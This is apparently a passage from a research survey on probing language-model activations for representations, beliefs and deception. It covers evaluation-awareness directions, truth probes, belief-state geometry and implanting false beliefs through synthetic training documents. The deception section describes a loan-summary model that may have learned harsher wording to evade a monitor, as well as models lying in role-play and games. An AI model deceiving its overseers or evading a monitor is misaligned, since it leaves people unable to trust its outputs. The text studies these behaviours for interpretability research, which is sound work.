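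Realists can reply that the magnetized filing was already magnetized before anyone brought a magnet. Similarly, we can see from network 1's weights, without choosing a map, that its first unit has no connection to its output. The wiring also gives us a reason to reject the XOR map for network 1, because that map uses a quantity that no part of the network computes. A transformer's wiring gives linear maps some of the support it gives linear probes, although much of each layer's computation is non-linear.

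But no edit or inspection of the weights will show whether network 2 holds b in its hidden layer or computes it only at the output. The most defensible position lies between the two views. If some intervention or fact about the wiring could reveal a difference, that difference is in the network, whether or not anyone has looked. If nothing could reveal one, the choice of description is a matter of convenience.

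Experiments could give strong evidence for or against a particular claim. In the logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues, the model answers YES to everything under the plain prompt, so a researcher would need to erase the validity direction under the prompt with four worked examples, where the model gets most answers right. If the model uses the verdict that the probe reads, this should push accuracy towards 50%, and erasing a direction fitted to scrambled labels should lower accuracy much less. Reversing the component along the validity direction should turn correct answers into wrong ones without affecting, say, the model's ability to repeat the premises. On problems that the model gets wrong, the probe should often read the wrong verdict, and correcting that verdict in the activations should correct the answer. These results should also hold for logical structures that were not used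 to fit the direction.

Those results would satisfy a realist about this one state, but an operationalist could accept them all too. Evidence on the wider dispute would have to come from comparing methods. If separately developed probes, erasure methods and alignment maps of different kinds keep identifying the same part of the network and predicting the same effects, the simplest explanation is that they are detecting something that was already there. If each method identifies a different part, and intervening on any of those parts controls the behaviour equally well, a claim about a state is incomplete unless it names the method used.

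## What a recovered state is about

Even when several methods indicate that a direction in a network's activations carries information the network uses, they don't establish what the direction represents, because a direction that predicts one label may predict others just as well. Researchers also disagree about whether the network, its training, or the person who chose the labels determines what a direction represents.

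### One accuracy, several contents

Klein describes two probes that have the same accuracy but different scores. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be 1 if it praises the food and 0 if it doesn't. The first probe's score is T, and the second's is T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the second probe gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to the rest. Both probes rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't, so both have an AUC of 1. But if someone edits a review to change only whether it praises the food, only the second score changes.

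If service and food always got the same rating in the data, their labels would be as hard to separate as "dog" and "fluffy-looking thing" in photographs where only dogs are fluffy.

### Resemblance, purpose and function

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with maps and scientific models. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, sorts their answers into three groups. He asks what a whole language model represents, but we can try the same answers on a single direction.

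One answer is that a thing represents what it resembles. But an inaccurate map of a city is still a map of that city, and the city resembles the map without representing it. For probing, the main difficulty is that a direction can resemble several things at once. A direction that correlates with praise for a restaurant's service usually correlates with praise for its food too, so resemblance alone doesn't determine which one it represents.

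Another answer is that a thing represents whatever its users intend it to represent. This view allows for inaccurate maps but makes misuse impossible. In Ruyant's example, someone navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon. We want to say that the map still represents Lisbon and that its user has made a mistake. Likewise, an account of representation should allow that a researcher who calls a direction "deception" can be wrong.

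The remaining group appeals to norms of appropriate use, which a map's makers or a community of users can set. Under these norms, the map is about Lisbon however any one traveller uses it. This account works well for a probe's score, because somebody built the score as an instrument for a stated purpose. It works less well for the activation, because gradient descent produced that direction and nobody set norms for its use.

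Shea's account seems better for the activation, because it makes content depend on what training favoured and not on the researcher's labels. But if two properties always occurred together in the training data, training gives no basis for choosing which one the activation represents. Tracking opinions about both food and service also helps a network predict text, so it could store a mixture of the two that English has no word for.

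### Testing what a score measures

Psychologists say an anxiety questionnaire has construct validity if it measures anxiety. Part of the evidence, called discriminant evidence, is that the score doesn't depend on a related property among people who are equally anxious. Klein applied this idea to probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each of four settings paired a target property with a "nuisance" property that could be mistaken for it, and Klein trained 70 standard linear probes per setting. In the most strongly correlated training samples, the two properties agreed in 90% of the examples.

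Klein then tested the probes on texts edited to change only the nuisance, keeping only the edits that two language models judged successful. Sensitivity is the average change in the score after such an edit, divided by the average gap between the two target classes. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would. The table covers the Qwen probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

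| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Equivalent probes | Sensitivity to nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 9 | 0.54–0.83 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 65 | 0.09–0.42 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 45 | 0.03–0.12 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 27 | 0.11–0.22 |

For some of the restaurant probes, changing what a review says about the food moves the "service" score most of the way to the other class.

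The two kinds of product-review probe help explain where this comes from. Words such as "not" occur in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, whereas "I" and "my" are about equally common in both. Yet when Klein made both kinds of word equally correlated with opinion in the training sample, the probes relied more on the first person than on negation. The network was the same throughout, and the probes' reliance on these words came from correlations in their training data, which Klein had chosen.

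The researcher is responsible for only part of it, though. Training on balanced data removed most of the net effect in three settings, but sensitivities of up to 0.28 remained for the restaurant reviews in Qwen. There, the directions for service and food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83 (1 would mean the same direction), so the two partly overlap in the model's own activations.

Removing the nuisance direction before fitting the probe also helped. For the biographies, it reduced sensitivity in Qwen from 0.22 to 0.07 with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But this works only for a nuisance that somebody has thought of. The restaurant results are also based on few edits, since the judges accepted only 41% of the 210 edits.

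### The choice of prompt

Some researchers measure "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They take the average activation on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on prompts that look like ordinary use, and score the resulting direction by how well it separates other prompts of the two kinds. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, points out that this method doesn't specify how to word the prompts. He wrote six framings of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text the same.

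The wording determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and size was +0.94 for one pair of framings and −0.82 for another that announced the test in the same words. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 negative, and the results of two published studies that disagree about the sign both fall within this range. Four models are very few for a correlation, but two other model families also produced both positive and negative correlations. In the main design, the choice of model alone explained only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Most of the rest came from models responding differently to different framings, so adding more test items wouldn't help much. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine pairs of framings, even on favourable assumptions.

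Directions built from different framings also differed, with a cosine similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Two directions built from the same framings on separate halves of the items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for truth probes, whose directions changed when the prompt told the model to judge correctness.

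Noël's title seems a little too strong. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so 0.37 is a considerable overlap, and he finds that 27.3% of the variance in the directions is common to all the framings. This shared part is the best candidate for a representation of being tested, but it could also come from something else that all six test framings share, such as a formal tone. The scoring prompts can't distinguish between these explanations, because a classifier based only on which words occur in a prompt separates their two classes with an AUC of 0.993. Noël makes no claim about whether models represent being tested.

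### Predicting activations from properties

Another way to deal with correlated properties is to turn the probe around. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, use an "encoding probe", a regression that predicts the activation from a list of properties. They measure its error as the share of the activations' variance that it leaves unexplained, 1 − R². To find out what a property Z contributes, they remove it from the list, fit the regression again, and compare:

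contribution of Z = error without Z − error with all properties

If a network stores only the current word, an ordinary probe could still predict the part of speech from that word. But in an encoding probe that already includes the word, the part of speech contributes nothing.

Shen and colleagues found that grammatical properties contributed something beyond the words themselves in the language model BERT. But they represented each word by a standard word vector, so any information about a word that the vector leaves out could look like grammar.

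The two kinds of probe can also rank properties differently. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but in the encoding probe, speech sounds contributed more than the speaker. After Shen and colleagues trained the model further to recognize speakers, its top layers encoded almost nothing except the speaker, but an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from them with some success.

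An encoding probe doesn't show what the network uses, and a property can affect the output while accounting for very little of the variance in the activations. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found a direction for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B that partly steered the model's predictions. The activations varied about 6,700 times as much along their most variable direction as along this one, so an encoding probe would give the birth-year direction almost no weight. An encoding probe's results also depend on the list of properties, which is again the researcher's choice.

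### Belief states

In all these cases the researcher has to guess what the network might represent. Some experiments avoid this by generating the training data from a known process, so theory predicts in advance what a good predictor should track.

The usual choice is a hidden Markov model, a process that is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and either stays in its current state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used a process called Mess3, which has three states and the tokens A, B and C. State 1 mostly emits A, state 2 mostly B and state 3 mostly C. The table gives the probability that the process emits B and moves to each state.

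| Current state | B, then state 1 | B, then state 2 | B, then state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0675 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | 0.00375 | 0.765 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.00375 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 |

A belief state η lists the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. (The term is technical and doesn't imply belief in the psychological sense.) When a token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state:

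η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table for that token. Multiplying by **1** adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Suppose an observer starts with a probability of one third for each state. If the first token is A, the table for A gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next is B, the new weight on state 2 is

0.85 × 0.0425 + 0.075 × 0.765 + 0.075 × 0.0425 ≈ 0.0967

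The weights on states 1 and 3 are 0.0579 and 0.0085. The three weights add up to 0.1632, the probability the observer gave to B before seeing it. Dividing each weight by this sum gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). One B has made state 2 the most likely, but state 1 remains plausible because of the earlier A.

Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each of the three tokens maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside it, and later tokens repeat this mapping on the copies. The belief states an observer can reach therefore form a fractal.

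### The fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences, without giving it the hidden states. They then used linear regression to fit a map b ≈ Wa + c from the final activation a to the correct belief state b. The predicted points formed the fractal.

A regression on 64 numbers might produce the fractal by accident, so they ran several controls. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It also appeared in held-out data when they fitted the regression to only 20% of the examples. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

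They did not test whether the network uses this information, but Emneby and colleagues did, on the same trained network. A regression like the original one recovered the belief states almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 0.0001, but steering the activations with it had virtually no effect on the predictions. They then used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and chose the penalty's strength by how well steering worked. This probe recovered the belief states less accurately, with an error of 0.004, but it steered the predictions mostly as intended.

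The reason is in the formula for the weight that a regression gives to each principal component, one of a set of perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the direction's covariance with the target, σ² is the variance of the activations along it, λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction along which the activations barely vary can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, small enough to be rounding error, held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. The original kind of probe therefore showed correctly that the activations encode the belief states, but its weights identified the wrong part of the activations.

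Later studies have extended the result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as building this geometry by moving information within the space of beliefs. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* prompted six language models that had not been trained for the task with long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. There is less evidence from natural language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained model for similar shapes and found one cluster of features that both prediction and intervention supported. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) warns that reading a belief state from activations doesn't by itself show that the network learned it, and compares trained networks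 with an untrained one.

### Hidden states or future tokens

Even in Mess3, where the researchers built the process themselves, the content isn't settled. By the process's own probabilities,

P(next token is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × P(state 1)

and the same holds for B with state 2 and C with state 3. A direction that encodes the probability of state 1 therefore also encodes the probability of A, on a different scale. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* notes that no linear probe can tell these two contents apart. Steering can't either, because any change to one is a change to the other.

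Other processes separate belief states from next-token predictions. Shai and colleagues trained a second transformer on a process in which different belief states often imply the same next-token probabilities. The distances between its representations of the 36 belief states matched the distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This held only when they combined the activations of all the layers. The network represented distinctions that make no difference to the next token but may matter for later ones.

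The activations could still be described as representing either hidden states or the probabilities of all future sequences. The tokens determine those probabilities, but Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, so the tokens don't determine which model produced them. Littman and colleagues' predictive states, which assume no hidden states, would describe the same activations. The network's function doesn't settle the choice either, because training rewarded it only for predicting tokens. Here, "it represents the hidden state" and "it represents the probabilities of future sequences" seem to describe the same fact, and the first description is natural mainly to someone who has seen the generator.

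In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) raise the same question about agents. They trained transformers on sequences in which two simple automata respond to each other. They also proved that any process with two streams of tokens can be described as two such agents interacting, so the data alone cannot show that two agents actually produced it.

The network's internal organization is better evidence. Ehrlich and colleagues extended a result for independent processes in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) and found that the transformer kept its beliefs about each agent in a separate subspace. When they replaced the belief about one agent, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implies, although such steering was less effective for some other processes. Separate beliefs also need fewer dimensions. If each agent has three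 states and the second has three possible actions, a joint belief needs 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 dimensions, while separate ones need 3 + 3 × 3 − 2 = 10. The network's use of the smaller format is a reason, independent of who built the data, to prefer the two-agent description.

### Uncertainty in the network and about it

After the tokens A and B, the activation in Shai and colleagues' network is a definite list of 64 numbers. It encodes a probability of 0.593 for state 2 and 0.355 for state 1, but the process is in exactly one state, which might be state 3. As with the model that gives rain a 70% chance, the activation is part of the network's ontic state but encodes an epistemic state about something outside the network. The activation can't show which state the process is in, because all three states are possible after A and B.

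Confusing the hidden state with the belief state leads people to blame the network for uncertainty that no observer could remove. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to identify the actual hidden state instead of the belief state. After A and B, the probe can be right at most 59.3% of the time. An ideal observer would do no better, so this limit isn't evidence of a poor representation.

The opposite mistake is to take a failure of the probe for uncertainty in the network. In the shuffled control, the regression put every activation near the centre of the triangle, which assigns a probability of about one third to each state. This is also the belief state of an observer who has seen no tokens. A researcher who looked only at the probe's output might conclude that the network represented the three states as equally likely, when the probe had learned nothing.

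A belief can also be judged against either the world or the evidence. If the process is in state 3 after A and B, then (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) gives the highest probability to the wrong state, but it is the correct belief given the evidence. If a network encoded (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) instead, the highest probability would be on the right state, but the evidence would not justify it. Harding requires that a representation could be wrong, so for a state that encodes uncertainty, a researcher has to specify which of these standards applies.

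## When probes and behaviour disagree about belief and deception

A language model can assert a sentence that a probe on its activations classifies as false. Azaria and Mitchell drew attention to this possibility in their 2023 paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". They trained a classifier on a model's activations for true and false statements, and it was accurate on their own datasets. But their title claims more than such an experiment can show, because the classifier learned which statements were true, and a model that produces a false statement may be mistaken or playing a role rather than lying.

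### Searching for truth without labels

Azaria and Mitchell needed statements that people had already labelled as true or false. Burns and colleagues (2022) wanted a method that didn't need labels, and called theirs contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs of statements that contradict each other, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". If the probe gives them the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the search adjusts the probe's weights to minimize the average over all pairs of

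(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term expresses the consistency condition that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. A probe that always returned one half would satisfy this, so the second term penalizes noncommittal outputs. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, but if both are 0.5, it is 0.25. In a LessWrong post, Hänni treats this as one case of a general method of writing down the relations that a concept satisfies and then searching the network for a feature that satisfies them.

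Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that arbitrary features, not just truth, can satisfy these relations. For any yes-or-no property of a pair, such as whether it mentions a city, a probe could return p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for pairs that have the property, and the reverse for pairs that don't. The loss would then be zero on every pair, whichever statements are true. It is also zero for a probe that labels every true statement false and every false one true. A linear probe can only compute such a feature if the activations have a suitable direction for it, so the method relies heavily on truth being more prominent in the activations than other such features. Hänni sees the same difficulty in searching for a model's utilities, because the expected value of any random quantity satisfies the same relations as expected utility.

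The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods on sentences with negations, which Azaria and Mitchell's datasets didn't contain. On a dataset of common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probe had some training on other negated sentences. Contrast-consistent search was also fragile. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain why more data may not solve the problem. Researchers can only train and test probes on settled facts, where "true" nearly always coincides with "true and easy to check online" or "believed by most Westerners".

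### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation should meet to count as a belief, and it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy. On questions where the model should have learned the answer, the beliefs we decode should mostly be true, because we attribute beliefs to a model on the grounds that true ones would help explain its success. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, since someone who controls the data could trick a model into believing almost anything. They rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

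Coherence requires that the decoded beliefs be roughly consistent with each other and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. If we can decode a belief about "Paris is in France" and another about "Proust was a French author", the same method should also decode a belief about the two sentences joined by "and".

Uniformity means that one decoding scheme works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. A probe that met this standard could read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers nobody knows. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the truth direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

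Finally, the model must use the representation as a belief to produce its output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and a researcher edits its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation as a belief. Such use is harder to test than the use of a grammatical property. If we edit the representation of "People" from plural to singular, we know that the next word should change from "are" to "is". But honest and deceitful models both benefit from true beliefs and use them differently, so we can't predict the effect of editing a belief without some idea of the model's goals.

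A model could therefore assert something false while a representation that meets all four standards marks it as false. We would expect this if the model were lying, so a conflict between probe and output doesn't by itself count against the probe. But a broken probe would also conflict with the output. The four standards can help tell these cases apart, because a researcher can check most of them on questions that give the model no reason to lie.

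Accuracy and use roughly match two of Harding's criteria, information and use. Uniformity has no counterpart in Harding's list, and it is only partly a fact about the network. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement because a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs "in some sense", but nobody could read them systematically. They add that better techniques may find uniformity where simple probes don't. On this point they are closer to the operationalists than to Harding.

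### Attitudes and contents

Even a perfect truth probe would leave out much of what we want to know about a model. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to find a system's propositional attitudes, states such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be the case. This takes more than finding which concepts are active, because "kill" and "humans" might both be active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal.

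Chalmers draws on two principles that recur in philosophical theories of mental content. According to information principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, for example during training. According to use principles, what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it causes. He thinks information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use principles often fail to determine exactly what a state represents. He notes that theories increasingly combine the two.

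Standard probing tests whether a model's activations carry information, but researchers must also intervene to test whether the model uses it. Causal tracing is a test of use. Researchers corrupt the model's processing of "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restore the original activations a few at a time to find which ones bring back the answer "Paris". They can then edit the layer identified by the tracing so that the model says "Rome". The edited model will also advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't answer "The Eiffel Tower". An edit can evidently change some of a belief's effects without changing others.

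When a probe indicates P and the model says not-P, the two principles diverge, because a use principle has to count the assertion among the state's effects. The probe may also be detecting a supposition rather than a belief. A model that reasons from "suppose it is raining" might represent rain in much the same way as one that believes it is raining, and a probe trained only on plain true and false statements has had no examples from which to learn the difference. Chalmers says that probing applies to belief-like attitudes but doesn't obviously extend to goals or probabilities.

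### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

The most careful measurements of a gap between probe and output concern plain factual knowledge, where nobody suspects the model of lying. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Given a scoring function S and a question q, they take every pair made up of a correct answer a and a plausible incorrect answer ã, and calculate

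K = share of pairs for which S(q, a) > S(q, ã)

K is the fraction of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which a function ranks the correct answer higher. Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs, so a function that ranks five of them properly has K = 0.83. Internal functions may use the model's activations, while external ones may use only its token probabilities. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function has a clearly higher average K than every external one.

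Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who someone married or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and had another language model mark them. Their internal function was a linear probe trained to predict correctness. The external functions included the probability of generating the answer and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. In all three models, the probe measured more knowledge than any external function. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

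For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer by hand, and for 9% of the questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it. A researcher who only sampled answers would conclude that the model doesn't know these facts.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions and the external functions had no training. Hu and colleagues also argued that a model's exact next-token probabilities identify the prompt. If so, some external function could compute whatever the probe computes, and the model would have no hidden knowledge under a literal reading of the definition. The result is better understood as a comparison between one trained probe and a few natural ways to read the output.

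In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information can be recovered by reading more of a model's output. They showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether there was a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to predict other details of the picture from the activations and from the highest logits for the first word of the answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three columns of figures are balanced accuracies for the object asked about, and the last is the average error in counting the other objects.

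| What the probe reads | Colour | Shape | Size | Error in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Activation at the best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| As many logits as the model has layers | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Twice as many logits | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Twice as many, but only the top 20 visible each time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 1.58 |

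The top two logits, which in practice belong to "yes" and "no", contain almost no information about colour. Several dozen logits contain as much information about colour as the activations do, but less about the rest of the scene. Probes could recover the object's properties even when the question hadn't mentioned them. So "the model knows more than it says" can mean that the model has more information than is in its chosen word, its top 20 logits or its whole output, and the claim may be true of the chosen word but false of the other two.

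### Implanted facts

Researchers who put a belief into a model themselves should have a better idea of what a probe ought to find. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 falsehoods, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. They compared three methods. The first put the claim in a system prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts written by another model. The second made targeted edits to the weights. The third trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks from a world where the claim was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

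Slocum and colleagues judged the depth of a belief by three things: whether the model applied it in related tasks, whether it kept to it under challenge, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for genuine knowledge. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model applied this claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To challenge the model, they either told it that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, or had a second model argue with it over four turns.

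The targeted edits did poorly throughout. The system prompt worked well in the related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged, and its activations differed from those for genuine knowledge. So the probe agreed with the model's wider behaviour, although the related tasks alone suggested that the model believed the claim. This counts in the probe's favour, even for dispositionalists, who think a probe matters to the extent that it predicts what a model will do.

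Slocum and colleagues say that the prompted model "knows" the claims are false. The probe results alone wouldn't justify this, because a claim the model has just read in its prompt might look different inside the network from one it learned in training, even if it accepts both. The description is reasonable because the model also retreats from the claims when challenged.

Training on documents produced beliefs that mostly passed all three tests. The models often defended them in debate and tried to persuade their opponent. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world, which were less robust and left detectable differences in the activations.

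These models also show a limit of the accuracy standard. If training has really made a model believe that cakes bake at 450°F, a good belief probe should classify that statement as true, but this would be an error in a test against the facts. Herrmann and Levinstein expect such cases to be rare, and they propose starting with true beliefs and extending the method to false ones later.

### Labelling a lie

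To check whether a deception detector works, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that we don't have such examples for strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling these examples requires a judgement about what the model believes and wants, so researchers would first have to settle the question that the detector was supposed to answer.

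Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without intending anything, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarize loan applications. Its reward favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or may just have picked up a habit of harsher wording, and its summaries don't show which.

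Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that they were, but it also narrated its posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing a story. This response would count as dishonest under MASK's rules, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. When they asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

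A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. But after MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They conclude that the Qwen prompt changes the model's beliefs about its identity, which would make "I am Qwen" false but honest. The persistence isn't conclusive, because a determined liar would also persist. However, the effect disappeared when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", which is some evidence that the model wasn't merely following instructions.

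Researchers could avoid the question of intent by looking only for statements that the model believes to be false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this, and counts a model as believing a claim if it meets any one of several criteria. One criterion is that the model has achieved a low loss on training data that it could predict well only by internalizing the claim. But Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that it is hard to know when training data meet this condition, because a model can learn to write fluently about a world without coming to believe in it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) instead uses behaviour to define a model's "default belief", which is what its ordinary assistant persona says consistently across five samples when it has no incentive to lie. Anything the model says during role-play that contradicts this belief then counts as a lie.

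By that definition, Gemini lies when it says that it is Qwen, but according to Smith and colleagues it is probably being honest. The same detector could score well under one definition and badly under the other, so its accuracy means little unless we know which definition was used to label the examples.

A probe's training data can blur the same distinction. When a model answers truthfully, the correct answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained only on truthful answers may learn either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes in a game where the model sometimes lied. When it lied, the probes still read the true answer at middle layers and inverted only at later ones. A researcher who looked only at a late layer could conclude that the network no longer represented the truth, when the probe had started to follow the output. The paper recommends scoring one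 fixed direction in every condition and breaking the link between an answer's meaning and the symbol the model outputs for it. *Not One Belief* (2026) kept a probe fixed throughout a conversation and found that, in Qwen2.5-7B, its readings moved with the answer the model kept. The probe could be tracking the model's changing beliefs or only its current answer.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, not whether the model believes it. In the paper, the direction that separated falsehoods people of an earlier era believed from other falsehoods was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's direction. The network therefore seems to represent what a character would endorse separately from what is true. If that holds up, a role-playing model could represent both at once, and asking whether it believes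 what it says would combine two questions, whether it represents the statement as true and whether it represents it as something the character would endorse.

### A model with two laws of gravity

Slocum and colleagues trained a language model on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. The model is a good test for the different views because its behaviour is inconsistent. It used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it could correctly identify the law as false. Suppose that a truth probe trained on unrelated facts classifies the law as false even while the model is using it to solve a problem.

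A realist would say that the network represents the law as false if something in the network uses this representation. The critique might depend on it, while the physics answers come from a separate pathway that training added. Until someone tests this, a realist should say only that the network contains the information.

An operationalist claims only that this probe, trained on these facts, classifies this statement as false in this context. That claim is true by supposition. It doesn't conflict with the physics answers, because it isn't about what the model would say, and it gives no grounds for calling the model a liar.

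Dispositionalists would probably call it in-between belief, since the model has some dispositions of a person who accepts the law and some of a person who rejects it. An interpretationist could say either that the model knows the real law and is playing along with the training documents, or that it believes the false one until somebody makes it look closely, since both attributions fit the behaviour so far.

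Further experiments could distinguish between several explanations. The researcher should read and edit the same truth direction in both tasks, using a direction fitted to scrambled labels as a control. It would also help to vary the stakes, for example by telling the model that engineers will use its answer to steer a real spacecraft.

| Probe's reading of the inverse-cube law | Effect of editing the reading | Effect of raising the stakes | Most likely account |
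|---|---|---|---|
| True in problems, false in critiques | Changes which law the model accepts, in both tasks | Little, unless it prompts the model to check the law | The belief changes with the context |
| False in both | Changes critiques but not solutions | None | The model has learned a habit of using the formula and doesn't consult what it knows |
| False in both | Changes critiques, and changes what the model does when the stakes are high | The model returns to the inverse-square law | The model knows the law is false and plays along when it seems harmless |

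Only the last account comes close to deception, and even then the model might be treating the exchange as fiction. To show that the model was trying to mislead someone, a researcher would have to vary what the listener already believes and find that the model's answers change accordingly.

Realists and dispositionalists could agree on how to describe the first and third patterns, but they would still disagree about the second. A realist would say that the model believes the inverse-square law but fails to apply it. A dispositionalist would say that a model which relies on the inverse-cube law in every calculation doesn't fully believe the inverse-square law. They would agree about everything the network computes and would do, and disagree only about which of these facts the word "believes" should refer to.

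## Whether a model's reports about itself are evidence of its internal states

If a researcher asks a model whether it believes the inverse-cube law or is only playing along, its answer is one more piece of behaviour. Models learn from their training data how people talk about their own thoughts, so a convincing answer might have nothing to do with what is happening in the network. To check it, the researcher needs some other way of knowing the state it describes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) solved this by changing the state himself and asking the model whether it noticed.

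### Four conditions

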